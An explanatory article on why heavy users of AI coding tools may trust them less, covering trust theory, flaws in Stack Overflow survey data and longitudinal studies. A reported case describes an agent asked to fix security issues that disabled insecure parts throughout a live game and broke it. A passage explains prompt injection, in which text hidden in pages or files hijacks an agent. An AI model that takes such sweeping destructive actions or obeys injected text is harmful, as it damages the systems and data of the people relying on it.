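# Why heavy users of capable AI tools sometimes grow less trusting over time

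## Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers who study trust in automation ask why people depend on some machines and reject others, and whether people's trust matches what the machines can do. Their early work covered autopilots, ships' navigation systems and controllers in paper mills, and they now ask the same questions about AI tools, including assistants and agents that write code. A heavy user here means someone who uses such a tool daily or has built up many sessions with it, not someone with long experience in a profession. Some heavy users come to trust their tools less, while others stop checking them, and one person can do both. This complicates the evidence, because much of it records only what people say or only what they do.

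A developer who runs a coding agent all day might say they trust it less than they did a year ago. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or using other tools.) That evening, the same developer might give it a long job, turn off the permission prompts, which ask the user to approve each action, and go to bed.

This developer is hypothetical, but in most respects resembles Simon Willison, a software engineer with 25 years' experience who blogs about AI tools. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) wrote that he got "enormous value" from running agents with as few restrictions as possible, but was "deeply concerned" about the risks. One agent spent 40 minutes getting a new model to run on awkward hardware while he had breakfast. By May 2026 he had stopped reviewing every line his agents wrote, even for production software.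 In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) attributed this to the agents' growing reliability and said he felt guilty about not reviewing all the code. He does not report a fall in trust, so that part of the example remains hypothetical.

The imaginary developer is being consistent, at least by the definitions most of the field uses. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the sense that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's output or letting it act, whatever the user feels about it. Lee and See connect the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude inclines a person towards an intention, and the intention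 becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often get in the way. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change what people do without changing their trust.

Conversely, a developer may doubt an agent but use it anyway, because a deadline leaves no time to write the code by hand or because they have arranged the work so that the agent's mistakes do little harm. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) makes a point about colleagues and managers that also applies here: people can cooperate with someone they do not trust if outside controls would punish deceit, or if they have nothing important at stake. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is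 an intention in the chain above. Lee and See object that such a definition confuses trust with the other things that shape intentions and actions. Lee and See's definition is more useful for explaining why a person's words and conduct diverge.

Programmers have also built outside controls of this kind. In *how i handle automated programming*, a developer explains that they had become the bottleneck in their own projects, mostly because they did not trust the models enough. They gave the agent a separate user account with minimal, mostly read-only permissions, then let it run without permission prompts. The developer who wrote *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (2026) says they do not trust the agents at all and trust themselves only trivially more. They also moved their agents to a separate account, away from stored credentials that could be used to do damage. Both developers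 relied partly on access limits instead of trust. The time a user lets an agent run unattended is therefore weak evidence of trust unless we also know what the agent could access. For the same reason, Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* instead of counting how often programmers accepted an assistant's suggestions, since acceptance is a behaviour and not trust itself.

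### How well trust fits the tool

Calibration is the match between a user's trust in a system on a given task and the system's reliability on that task. A developer's trust is well calibrated if, for example, they expect nine in ten of an agent's bug fixes to work and nine in ten do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, as when someone merges an agent's database code unread because its web pages have always been good. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is less trust than the reliability warrants, as when a programmer rewrites by hand the kind of routine code that an agent has got right a hundred times.

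Lee and See add two measures that matter for experienced users. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is specific can trust an agent's tests but doubt its security work, or trust the agent less while it works in unfamiliar code.

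The corresponding terms for behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted the ways people go wrong with automation into misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance. In the 1990s the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when paper mill operators rejected their automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produced them by ignoring how rare the real fault was. If a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand and the alarm also sounds on 1% of the healthy flights, crews will get roughly ten false alarms for each true one. Abuse is the automation of a job by designers and managers without regard for the people left supervising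 it.

Complacency and automation bias are narrower terms for how misuse comes about. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually after a long run without noticed errors. For example, a developer might read an agent's first fifty changes closely, find nothing wrong, and approve the fifty-first without careful review. Willison fears this in himself because he thinks he becomes more likely to trust a model at the wrong moment each time it writes correct code without his close attention. Automation bias means letting a system replace one's own judgement, either by following its advice or by missing what it misses. A radiologist shows this bias by overlooking a visible fracture because the software marked nothing.

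Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people more inclined to trust automation were better at catching its failures when its reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. A single laboratory result from 1993 is weak evidence about AI agents, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who say they trust a tool are the ones who fail to check it.

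### Ability and access

Treating trust as a single quantity, as this section has so far, is too crude for agents. Mayer and colleagues divide the grounds for trusting a person into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust a brilliant analyst with its figures but not with an important customer. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit motive. Each "may vary independently of the others". For example, an employee might hide mistakes from a mentor known to be highly skilled and honest, because the mentor has no attachment to the employee and might put the company first.

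Software has no obvious goodwill, and Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for parties who seem to act of their own will. For machines, Lee and See use the parallel terms performance, process and purpose.

| Between people (Mayer and colleagues) | In automation (Lee and See) | The matching question about a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does and how reliably | Does its code work? |
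| Integrity | Process: how the system operates, and whether that suits the situation | Does it go about the job in ways the user accepts? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Did its makers design it for this, and whose interests does it serve? |

What an agent will do with access to files, passwords and live systems depends mostly on process and purpose, and good code is only partial evidence of it. Willison's weblog entries on coding agents (2026) include a case from Spawn, an online game whose company lets AI agents change the live product. When the company tried using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the fixes from a security review, everything stopped working because the agent had turned off the insecure parts throughout the product. An owner could still think as highly of the model's ability to find security flaws but be much less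 willing to let it work on a running system.

Trust in access can also drop when an agent has done no bad work. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads the text carries them out. Willison's rule is to assume that anyone who can get text in front of an agent controls what it does next. He worries most about agents that combine private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A developer who learns of this has a reason to trust the agent less with passwords even if its code has improved, since greater skill would make a hijacked agent more effective. In October 2026 Willison let an agent work for over 12 hours on a database extension far too large for him to review. In November he published tools for sandboxes, closed environments that limit the files and network connections open to an agent's code. His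 posts show that he trusts agents' ability much more than he trusts them with access, though not that his trust in access has fallen over time. Someone with similar views could think AI tools are excellent and still answer "no" when asked whether they trust them.

### Three meanings of "heavy users trust AI less"

The claim that heavy users of AI tools grow less trusting over time can mean that average trust is falling across a population of users, that heavy users trust less than light users at a given time, or that a person's trust falls as they use a tool more. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

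To show that average trust is falling, researchers have to ask comparable samples the same question over several years. Surveys of developers have recorded such falls, but an average can fall without anyone losing trust, because the group of users changes. Suppose that 100 early adopters rate their trust at 7 out of 10, and at 7.5 a year later. In the meantime, 100 colleagues start using the tool because their employer told them to, and they rate their trust at 4. The average falls from 7 to 5.75.

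A single survey can compare heavy and light users if it records how much each person uses the tool. But people who distrust a tool tend to avoid it, which creates selection bias. Suppose heavy users' trust started at 8 and fell to 7 with experience, while light users' trust stayed at 5. The survey would correctly show that heavy users are more trusting, but a careless reader would conclude that use builds trust, when in this example it reduced trust. The most disappointed users may also have quit, which would remove them from the heavy group.

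To learn whether a person's trust falls with use, researchers must question the same people more than once. Shah and colleagues questioned 71 computer science students before and after a lecture with a short exercise on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and again after a ten-day project with it. But trust may also change because companies replace their models every few months, reports of accidents circulate, or people move on to different work. To attribute a change to use itself, researchers must compare people with similar people who used the tool less over the same period, ideally because the researchers randomly assigned them to use it less.

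Even when a fall in trust is well measured, whether it is good or bad depends on how reliable the agent is. For simplicity, trust here means the share of tasks a user expects an agent to get right. If the true figure for some kind of task is 70%, a user whose trust falls from 90% to 70% has improved. A user who drops from 90% to 40% has gone from overestimating the agent by 20 points to underestimating it by 30, and will probably redo a lot of sound work by hand. If a new model then raises the true figure to 90% while a user at 70% slides to 60% after one memorable failure, the fall is a mistake. Trust can also fall by 30 points while calibration stays perfect, if a user who correctly expected 90% on easy tasks moves on to hard ones and correctly expects 60%.

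Measured trust can also fall when users learn to tell tasks apart. A developer new to an AI agent might expect it to succeed 80% of the time on every kind of task. After a year, the same developer might expect 95% on routine web code and 40% on changes to old databases, and be right about both. They would then give a single figure of 67% or 68% for an even mix of the two. A survey would record this as a loss of trust, even though the developer may well be giving the agent more web code than ever.

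## Whether heavy users trust AI less: what surveys show

In surveys of developers, those who use AI tools most say they trust them more than lighter users do. The best-known of these surveys comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which has polled developers every year since 2011 and began asking about AI in 2023. Average trust in that survey fell between 2024 and 2025, but much of the fall probably came from a change in who answered the question.

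### Daily and weekly users

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that in 2025, 49% of developers who used AI tools daily trusted them, compared with 30% of weekly users. It also describes a February 2026 poll of almost 900 people, in which 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. General attitudes followed a similar pattern in the full 2026 survey. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62% of all respondents.

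People who trust a tool have more reason to use it every day, so this does not mean that use builds trust. Suppose 400 of 1,000 developers trust AI before they have used it much, and no one's later experience changes their mind. If 65% of the trusting developers and 45% of the others become daily users, there will be 530 daily users, and 260 of them, or 49%, will trust AI. If the other 470 developers use AI weekly, 140 of them, or 30%, will trust it. The 49% and 30% match Stack Overflow's percentages, even though use has no effect on trust in this example.

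Daily use could even have lowered trust, if daily users started out trusting AI more than they do now. It might also have raised trust, since daily users learn which jobs to give an assistant and so see fewer failures. Or the kind of work might explain both use and trust. A developer who writes routine web pages gets good results from AI and so has reason both to use it daily and to trust it, unlike a colleague who maintains an obscure database system. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by following the same users over time, as the studies in the next section do.

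### Long experience is different from heavy use

News reports about the survey often say that experienced developers are the most sceptical of AI. This is true of developers with long careers, but they are also less likely than their younger colleagues to use AI every day. Stack Overflow (2025) published both sets of answers by career stage:

| Career stage | Use AI tools daily | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
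|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to code | 39.5% | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| 1–5 years' work | 55.5% | 34.1% | 43.2% |
| 5–10 years' work | 52.8% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| 10 years or more | 47.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |

The February 2026 poll found the same order among working developers: 68% of those early in their careers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of those in mid-career and 56% of the most experienced.

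Career length also makes little difference to trust. The newest working developers and the most experienced differ by only three points, and differences in how often they use AI could account for most of that. Daily use is 8.2 points lower among the most experienced. In the 2025 survey, 33% of all respondents trust AI. If 49% of daily users do, then the rate among everyone else, including people who never use it, must be about 18%. If those two rates held at every career stage, the difference in daily use alone would produce a gap of about 2.5 points. However, experienced developers may use AI less because they trust it less.

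People learning to code do not fit the pattern, since they trust AI the most and are the least likely to use it daily. Perhaps AI tools handle beginners' exercises well, or perhaps beginners notice fewer of the mistakes.

### The fall from 43% to 33%

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. The share who trusted it highly or somewhat fell from 43% in the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) to 33% in 2025, a result the company announced in a press release titled *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Distrust rose from 31% to 46%. The share of developers who were favourable towards using AI tools in their work also fell, from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025.

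| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the whole survey | about 65,400 | 49,009 |
| Responses to the trust question | 37,302 | 33,244 |
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 26.6% | not listed |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

The listed answers for 2025 add up to 78.4%, so the remaining 21.6% presumably chose a neutral answer. Developers answered the survey between 29 May and 23 June 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Only 31% of respondents used AI agents at work then, and 14% used them daily. The 2025 results therefore mostly describe people's views of chat assistants and autocomplete.

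Stack Overflow has given at least three figures for trust in AI in 2025: 33%, 29% and 31%. The published answers support 33%, the share of all respondents who chose "highly trust" or "somewhat trust". In *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), the company wrote that trust had fallen from 40% to 29%, which matches the "somewhat trust" answers alone (40.3% and 29.6%) with the decimals cut off. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, described a similar drop, from about 40% to about 30%, in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*. The 2026 results page gave the 2025 figure as 31%, for unclear reasons. Someone may have copied the wrong number, since 31.1% of developers with ten or more years' experience trusted AI, and 31% was also the company's figure for *distrust* in 2024.

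The company's prose is unreliable in other places too. In its 2025 press release, it stated that three quarters of users "don't trust AI answers". The figure comes from a question about when developers would still want help from a person if AI could one day do most coding, and 75% ticked the option "When I don't trust AI’s answers". A developer who trusts AI nearly all the time could tick that box. Readers could easily mistake the 75% for the share who distrust AI, which was 46% on the question that measured distrust.

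### Who answered the question

The trust question in 2024 seems to have gone only to people who used AI. That year 60,907 developers answered a question about whether they used AI tools, and 61.8% of them, about 37,600, said yes. Almost the same number, 37,302, answered the question about trust. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the question about use and 33,244 answered the one about trust, even though more than a fifth of them did not use AI. The 2024 trust figure therefore describes users, while the 2025 figure also includes non-users, many of whom presumably avoided AI because they did not trust it.

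The published numbers allow a rough estimate of trust among AI users alone in 2025. Out of every 100 respondents, 47.1 used AI daily and 17.7 weekly. At trust rates of 49% and 30%, those two groups include about 28 people who trust AI. Another 13.7 respondents used it monthly or less often. If none of these occasional users trusted AI, then 28 of 78.5 users did, or 36%. Only 32.7 of the 100 respondents trusted AI, so even if all of them were users, the share among users could not exceed 42%. Trust among users therefore fell from 43% to between 36% and 42%, a drop of one to seven points, compared with ten in the headline figures. This assumes that Stack Overflow calculated the daily and weekly figures from the same answers as the total.

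The rise in distrust also shrinks, by an amount that depends on how many non-users distrusted AI. If all of them did, distrust among users would have been 31%, the same as the year before. This is unlikely, since some non-users must have been neutral. If two thirds distrusted it, the figure for users would be 40%, still a clear increase.

The fall in favourable views from 72% to 60% is even less reliable. In 2024, the number of answers (45,873) matched the number of people who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone answered, including the 16.2% who neither used AI nor planned to. If none of that group viewed AI favourably, 71% of the rest did, about the same as in 2024. The whole drop could therefore come from including this group. The smaller fall the year before, from 77% to 72%, needs another explanation.

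Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which compares the two surveys, attributes part of the change in trust among people learning to code to a neutral option that the company says it introduced in 2025. But the 2024 survey already had a neutral option, and more than a quarter of respondents chose it.

A third Stack Overflow question, about how well AI tools handle complex tasks, gives some idea of how opinion changed among developers who had one. In 2025 the survey added an answer for developers who did not use AI for such tasks or did not know. Excluding those who chose it, 36% rated AI as good or very good at complex tasks, the same as in 2024, while the share who rated it bad or very poor rose from 43% to 48%. The true shift could be larger, since some of the excluded developers may avoid AI for complex tasks because they think it is bad at them. Even so, the result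 looks more like the modest fall in trust estimated above than the collapse reported in headlines.

### When the mix of users changes

As the previous section explained, a change in the mix of users can also lower average trust without anyone losing trust. Suppose 60% of enthusiastic developers trust AI, but only 20% of reluctant ones do. At first, 80 enthusiasts and 20 reluctant developers use an AI tool. Of these, 48 enthusiasts and 4 reluctant developers trust it, so average trust is 52%. Two years later the tool has become standard, and 100 enthusiasts and 100 reluctant developers use it. Now 60 enthusiasts and 20 reluctant developers trust it, so the average has fallen to 40%, though nobody has changed their mind. Even if trust among enthusiasts had risen to 70%, the average would still have fallen to 45%.

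Something like this may have happened among Stack Overflow's respondents. The share who used AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Suppose that trust among users was 39% in 2025, the middle of the range worked out above. Then, out of every 100 respondents, about 27 of the 62 users trusted AI in 2024, and about 31 of the 79 users did in 2025. If the original 62 had not changed their views, about four of the 17 newcomers, or 24%, would have had to trust AI to make up the difference. That is quite believable for people who had put off using AI until 2025, given that 30% of weekly users trusted it. No published figure shows what the newcomers thought, so the calculation shows only that a change in the mix could explain the rest of the fall.

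Average trust also depends on which countries respondents come from. In the 2025 survey, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 41% in Ukraine, 28% in the United States, 23% in the United Kingdom and 22% in Germany. If German developers replaced Indian ones in a tenth of the sample, average trust would drop by more than three percentage points. Stack Overflow does not choose its respondents, so the mix of countries can change from year to year. The sample has also been shrinking fast.

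### The 2026 survey

The company's headline for 2026 was the opposite of the one in 2025. Stack Overflow (2026) announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The survey drew 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered the question about trust. But the question was new. Stack Overflow had replaced the scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" with six statements and asked which one applied:

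| Answer in 2026 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 6,872 | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

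The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "I trust it". It includes developers who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, who might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. Nobody can tell how the old answers would map onto the new ones, so comparing these two questions can't show whether trust rose or fell.

The result also depends heavily on which answers one counts as trust. Counting only people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23% for 2026, while counting everyone in 2025 who chose an answer other than "highly distrust" gives 80%. Depending on the cut-off, one could report that trust had hardly moved or that it had fallen by more than half. Earlier surveys contain similar contrasts. In 2024, 43% trusted the accuracy of AI output, but 66% of those who answered a different question picked lack of trust in the output as a challenge for their company or team. In 2025, 87% said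 they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. Many of them could have reported "some level of trust" a year later, as 87% of respondents did, without contradicting themselves.

The question's subject also changed, from the accuracy of AI tools to output in general, including output from agents. The new answers overlap, since a developer may trust AI for many tasks and also trust it only when the output is easy to check. Hardly any non-users seem to have taken part. Only 74 people chose the answer for people who were unsure or did not use AI, whereas more than a fifth of respondents to the 2025 trust question were non-users. Leaving non-users out would raise the trust figure even if the wording had not changed.

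The most common answer in 2026 was trusting output that is easy to verify. This hardly counts as trust under Lee and See's definition, which requires uncertainty and the possibility of harm. A developer who can run a test in ten seconds and throw away the code if it fails risks very little by accepting AI's help. This is a sensible way to work with a tool whose reliability varies, and someone could do it for ten hours a day. Only one developer in fifteen chose the answer closest to Lee and See's meaning, the one about important work decisions.

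The 2026 figures on favourable views are more informative, because the wording changed less and the people who answered were probably nearly all users. Stack Overflow found that 62% were very or somewhat favourable, which looks like a slight recovery from 60% in 2025. It is better to compare it with 2024, when the question also went to people who used AI or planned to:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
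| Very favourable | 23.6% | 31.6% |
| Favourable ("somewhat favourable" in 2026) | 48.3% | 30.4% |
| Unfavourable ("somewhat unfavourable" in 2026) | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 1.2% | 6.9% |

On this comparison, the share with a very favourable view grew by a third, while the share with an unfavourable view of either kind more than tripled, from 6.4% to 21.5%. The new labels may have pushed some mildly favourable people into the top category, but they can hardly explain such a large rise in unfavourable views. This is the best evidence in the series that AI's users now include many more unhappy people, but it does not show that anyone who used to like AI has turned against it. The shares would change in the same way if enthusiasts grew keener while reluctant colleagues started using AI. Use certainly kept spreading. In a smaller Stack Overflow poll in April 2026, 59% of developers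 used agents, almost double the share a year earlier.

### Who takes part

Stack Overflow advertises its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and anyone can fill it in. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers worldwide.

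This matters more for questions about AI than for most others, because AI has changed who visits Stack Overflow. In 2025, 35% of respondents said they visited the site after running into problems with AI answers. In 2026, 64% said they visited less often for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more often to check the source of an AI answer. Developers whose assistants answer everything well have little reason to visit and will probably never see the survey, while those whose assistants keep getting things wrong may visit every week. If so, disappointed users have become overrepresented in the sample, and average trust would fall in the survey without falling among developers as a whole.

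The sample shrank by more than half in two years, from about 65,400 responses in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. The bias could also run in the other direction, since people excited about AI may be more willing to answer dozens of questions about it. Fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the question about trust, and those who did may differ from the rest.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells access to answers written by people, and when it announced the 2025 results, Chandrasekar said that the company provided "a trusted human intelligence layer in the age of AI". It therefore had a reason to publicise distrust of AI. But the following year it was just as ready to announce a huge increase in trust, so a preference for dramatic headlines may explain its choices equally well.

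### Other developer surveys

A survey that recruited people differently and repeated the same trust question each year would be the best check on these results. The other available figures are only a partial substitute. In the 2025 developer survey for Solidity, a programming language for blockchain software, 88% of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% expressed distrust in the output. That is close to Stack Overflow's 46%, but the Solidity figure covers a single year and a narrow group whose code often controls money.

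InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, and only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. This fall is much steeper than any in Stack Overflow's results, and at first sight it supports the idea that heavy users are becoming disillusioned.

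Developers may estimate smaller time savings without trusting AI any less. They may have stopped counting hours they now take for granted, or they may produce more code and spend the saved time reviewing it. Reviewing does seem to have become a burden. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which teams reported pressure on code review and worries about reliability. Atlassian also found that engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. A leader who checks other people's AI-written code all day sees many of its faults but may rarely use the tools personally, so a survey that sorted people by their own use would count this leader as a light user.

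Many developers who think well of AI still check its work. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that agents now rank among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that developers still use manual checks to decide what goes into production. Similarly, the most common answer in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, given by almost half of respondents, was that they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work.

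## What happens when the same users are followed over time

Stack Overflow surveys a different set of developers each year, so its results cannot show whether individual developers changed their minds. The few researchers who have questioned the same AI users more than once found only small changes in average trust. In the one study that counted how many users gained or lost trust, more than a third lost trust within about ten days, but slightly more users gained it.

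### The first days and weeks

Shah and colleagues measured trust in GitHub Copilot three times among 71 students in an advanced software engineering course in spring 2025, half of whom had never used it. The students first rated their trust near the start of an 80-minute lecture. The instructor then explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot, pointed out some of its mistakes, and gave the class 13 minutes to try it on a small task. Students answered the same questions at the end of the lecture, and again after a ten-day project in which each used Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a beginners' code editor of about 23,500 lines that comes with Python. The feature needed only about 30 lines of code, but students had to work out where in the program those lines belonged.

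In the second and third questionnaires, students also reported whether their trust had changed since the start of the lecture or project:

| | During the lecture | During the project |
|---|---|---|
| Trust increased | 35 students (49%) | 28 students (39%) |
| No change | 24 (34%) | 17 (24%) |
| Trust decreased | 12 (17%) | 26 (37%) |

Students were more than twice as likely to lose trust during the project as during the lecture (p = 0.03). But even during the project, slightly more students gained trust than lost it. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 out of 5 to 3.08 and then 3.15, though neither increase was statistically significant. An average can rise while a third of the class loses trust. For example, if 28 students had moved up by one point and 26 had moved down by one, it would have risen by 0.03.

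Students who gained trust in the lecture were only slightly more likely than the others to lose trust during the project. Of the 35 who gained trust, 14 (40%) did so, compared with 12 of the other 36 (33%). Earlier experience with Copilot also made little difference, as 39% of students who had used it before lost trust during the project, compared with 34% of those who had not.

Of the students who lost trust during the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code. The same share said that Copilot needs a competent programmer, a label the researchers used when students had to do part of the job by hand. One student gave Copilot the entire code base and repeatedly asked it where to add the menu item, but "had to go and find it myself". Some students came to trust Copilot more even though they found that it needed help. Among those who gained trust, 57% cited correct code, but 29% also said that Copilot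 needs a competent programmer, as did 29% of those whose trust stayed the same.

The lecture had a similarly mixed effect. Nine of the 12 students who lost trust in Copilot during the lecture mentioned its incorrect code when explaining why, but so did nine of the 35 who gained trust. Students were also much more confident afterward that they could predict what Copilot would do next time (3.58 out of 5, up from 2.59), which may be why seeing it fail did not reduce more students' trust.

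The project was much harder than the exercise in the lecture, so a student who lost trust may have become better calibrated by learning how Copilot copes with harder work. Shah and colleagues did not measure how reliable Copilot was for each student, so they could not tell whether a loss of trust was an improvement or an overreaction. They also had no comparison group, and they warn that students may have taken the instructor's lecture as an endorsement.

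Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, did have a comparison group. They randomly assigned engineers at a large software company who were new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to continue without AI tools. The 35 new users who completed the trial came to like AI coding tools more (from 2.72 to 3.61 out of 5) and to find them more useful (from 2.93 to 3.51). Their trust did not change significantly. Their agreement that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, just short of statistical significance.

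The same split between usefulness and trust was present before the trial began. Among engineers with at least a couple of weeks' experience with Copilot, 86% considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of less experienced engineers. But only about 20% of each group trusted the tools' code.

But this is weak evidence that trust stays the same. With 35 people, a before-and-after comparison will usually miss a change smaller than about half a standard deviation. The engineers also got less than three weeks of daily practice, since those with access to Copilot reported using AI in only 56% of their daily diary entries. Many spent their days in meetings or on other work that did not involve writing code. Butler and colleagues also reported averages, so some engineers may have lost trust while others gained it, as happened among the students.

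### A small fall over 15 cases

A much larger sample can reveal much smaller changes. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed each of 418 adults in the United Kingdom an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included an estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that estimate was, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced that estimate. Participants rated each assessment for trust and trustworthiness from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings because they were almost identical.

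Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but totaled only about three points over the whole task, from a starting level of about 72. Participants saw the cases in random order, so harder cases at the end cannot explain the fall. Their average score on a general questionnaire about trust in the system barely changed, from 3.93 out of 5 before the task to 3.89 after it.

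The researchers knew the correct diagnoses but did not show them to the participants, so finding out that the system had been wrong cannot explain the drop in trust. People may have reacted to low reliability scores or to maps that highlighted odd parts of the image, or they may have grown tired. The session took 34 minutes on average, so the result is little evidence of what happens over months of use.

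Before the task, Ventura and colleagues gave five groups different introductions to the system. One group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could change the system's answer a great deal. When the researchers added the introductions to their analysis, the fall in trust was no longer significant (p = 0.134), and they concluded that experience over time no longer explained the changes in trust.

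Telling people about the limitation did not explain the fall in trust, and there is no sign that it prevented one. The original analysis estimated a single trend for all 418 people, a fall of 0.2 points per case. The new analysis estimated a separate trend for each of the five groups. Its estimate for the group told about the limitation was also a fall of 0.2 points, but that group was only about a fifth of the sample, so the estimate was less certain and could easily fail to reach significance. The trends in the other four groups did not differ significantly from this one.

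The warning about the system's limitation may have unexpectedly increased people's overall trust in it. The group that received the warning rated the system's assessments about six points higher than the group that saw no examples. But the warned group had also seen examples of confident and unconfident predictions, so the warning may not have caused the difference.

### Six months of use

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, come closest to studying heavy users. They questioned professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people took part both times. In each round, more than half of the participants used AI assistants daily.

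Vella and Blincoe did not report a trust rating, so their evidence about trust comes mainly from written comments. In both rounds, engineers described treating the AI's output sceptically and actively steering the AI. One wrote in October that they did not trust AI for "strategic or critical code". In April, the same engineer stressed that it was important to notice when a model "has lost the thread of the problem" and stop it. By then, some engineers had also learned to break work into smaller pieces to make the assistant less likely to go wrong.

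Other engineers changed their habits, but not all in the same direction. One recalled "using the tools a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, with more fact-checking. Another now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. Vella and Blincoe did not count how many people had changed in each direction, because they were looking for themes in the comments. One open question also changed between rounds, from how AI had helped or hindered work to what unexpected benefits or challenges it had brought. This change may have prompted different kinds of comments.

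The ratings suggest that engineers became less comfortable with AI in some respects without finding it less useful. In both rounds, 84% said that AI had improved their productivity, but the share who felt it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback on their work rose from 14% to 27%. The share who ranked output quality as their main concern fell from 44% to 36%, while the share who put maintainability first rose from 3% to 19%. Perhaps engineers had begun to maintain code that their AI assistants wrote months earlier. A single question about trust could miss this shift, since an engineer might worry less about whether the code works today and more about whether anyone will be able to change it next year.

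Between the two rounds, 82% of the engineers changed the combination of AI tools they used, and the average number of tools rose from 1.9 to 2.9, so an engineer who became less cautious may have switched to a better assistant. The study also left out anyone who had stopped using AI, which would hide the most severe losses of trust. Only four of the 111 people who responded in April said they did not use AI assistants, and some of those may never have started, but many of the original participants did not respond at all. Vella and Blincoe checked that the people who dropped out resembled those who remained in characteristics such as gender, role and experience, but did not report comparing the two groups' attitudes to AI.

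Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, found movement towards reliance instead. They surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months:

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 | 36 | 23 |
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Think, then search the internet, then ask ChatGPT | 14% | 26% | 39% |
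| Perceived reliability of AI (1–8) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Perceived data safety (1–8) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

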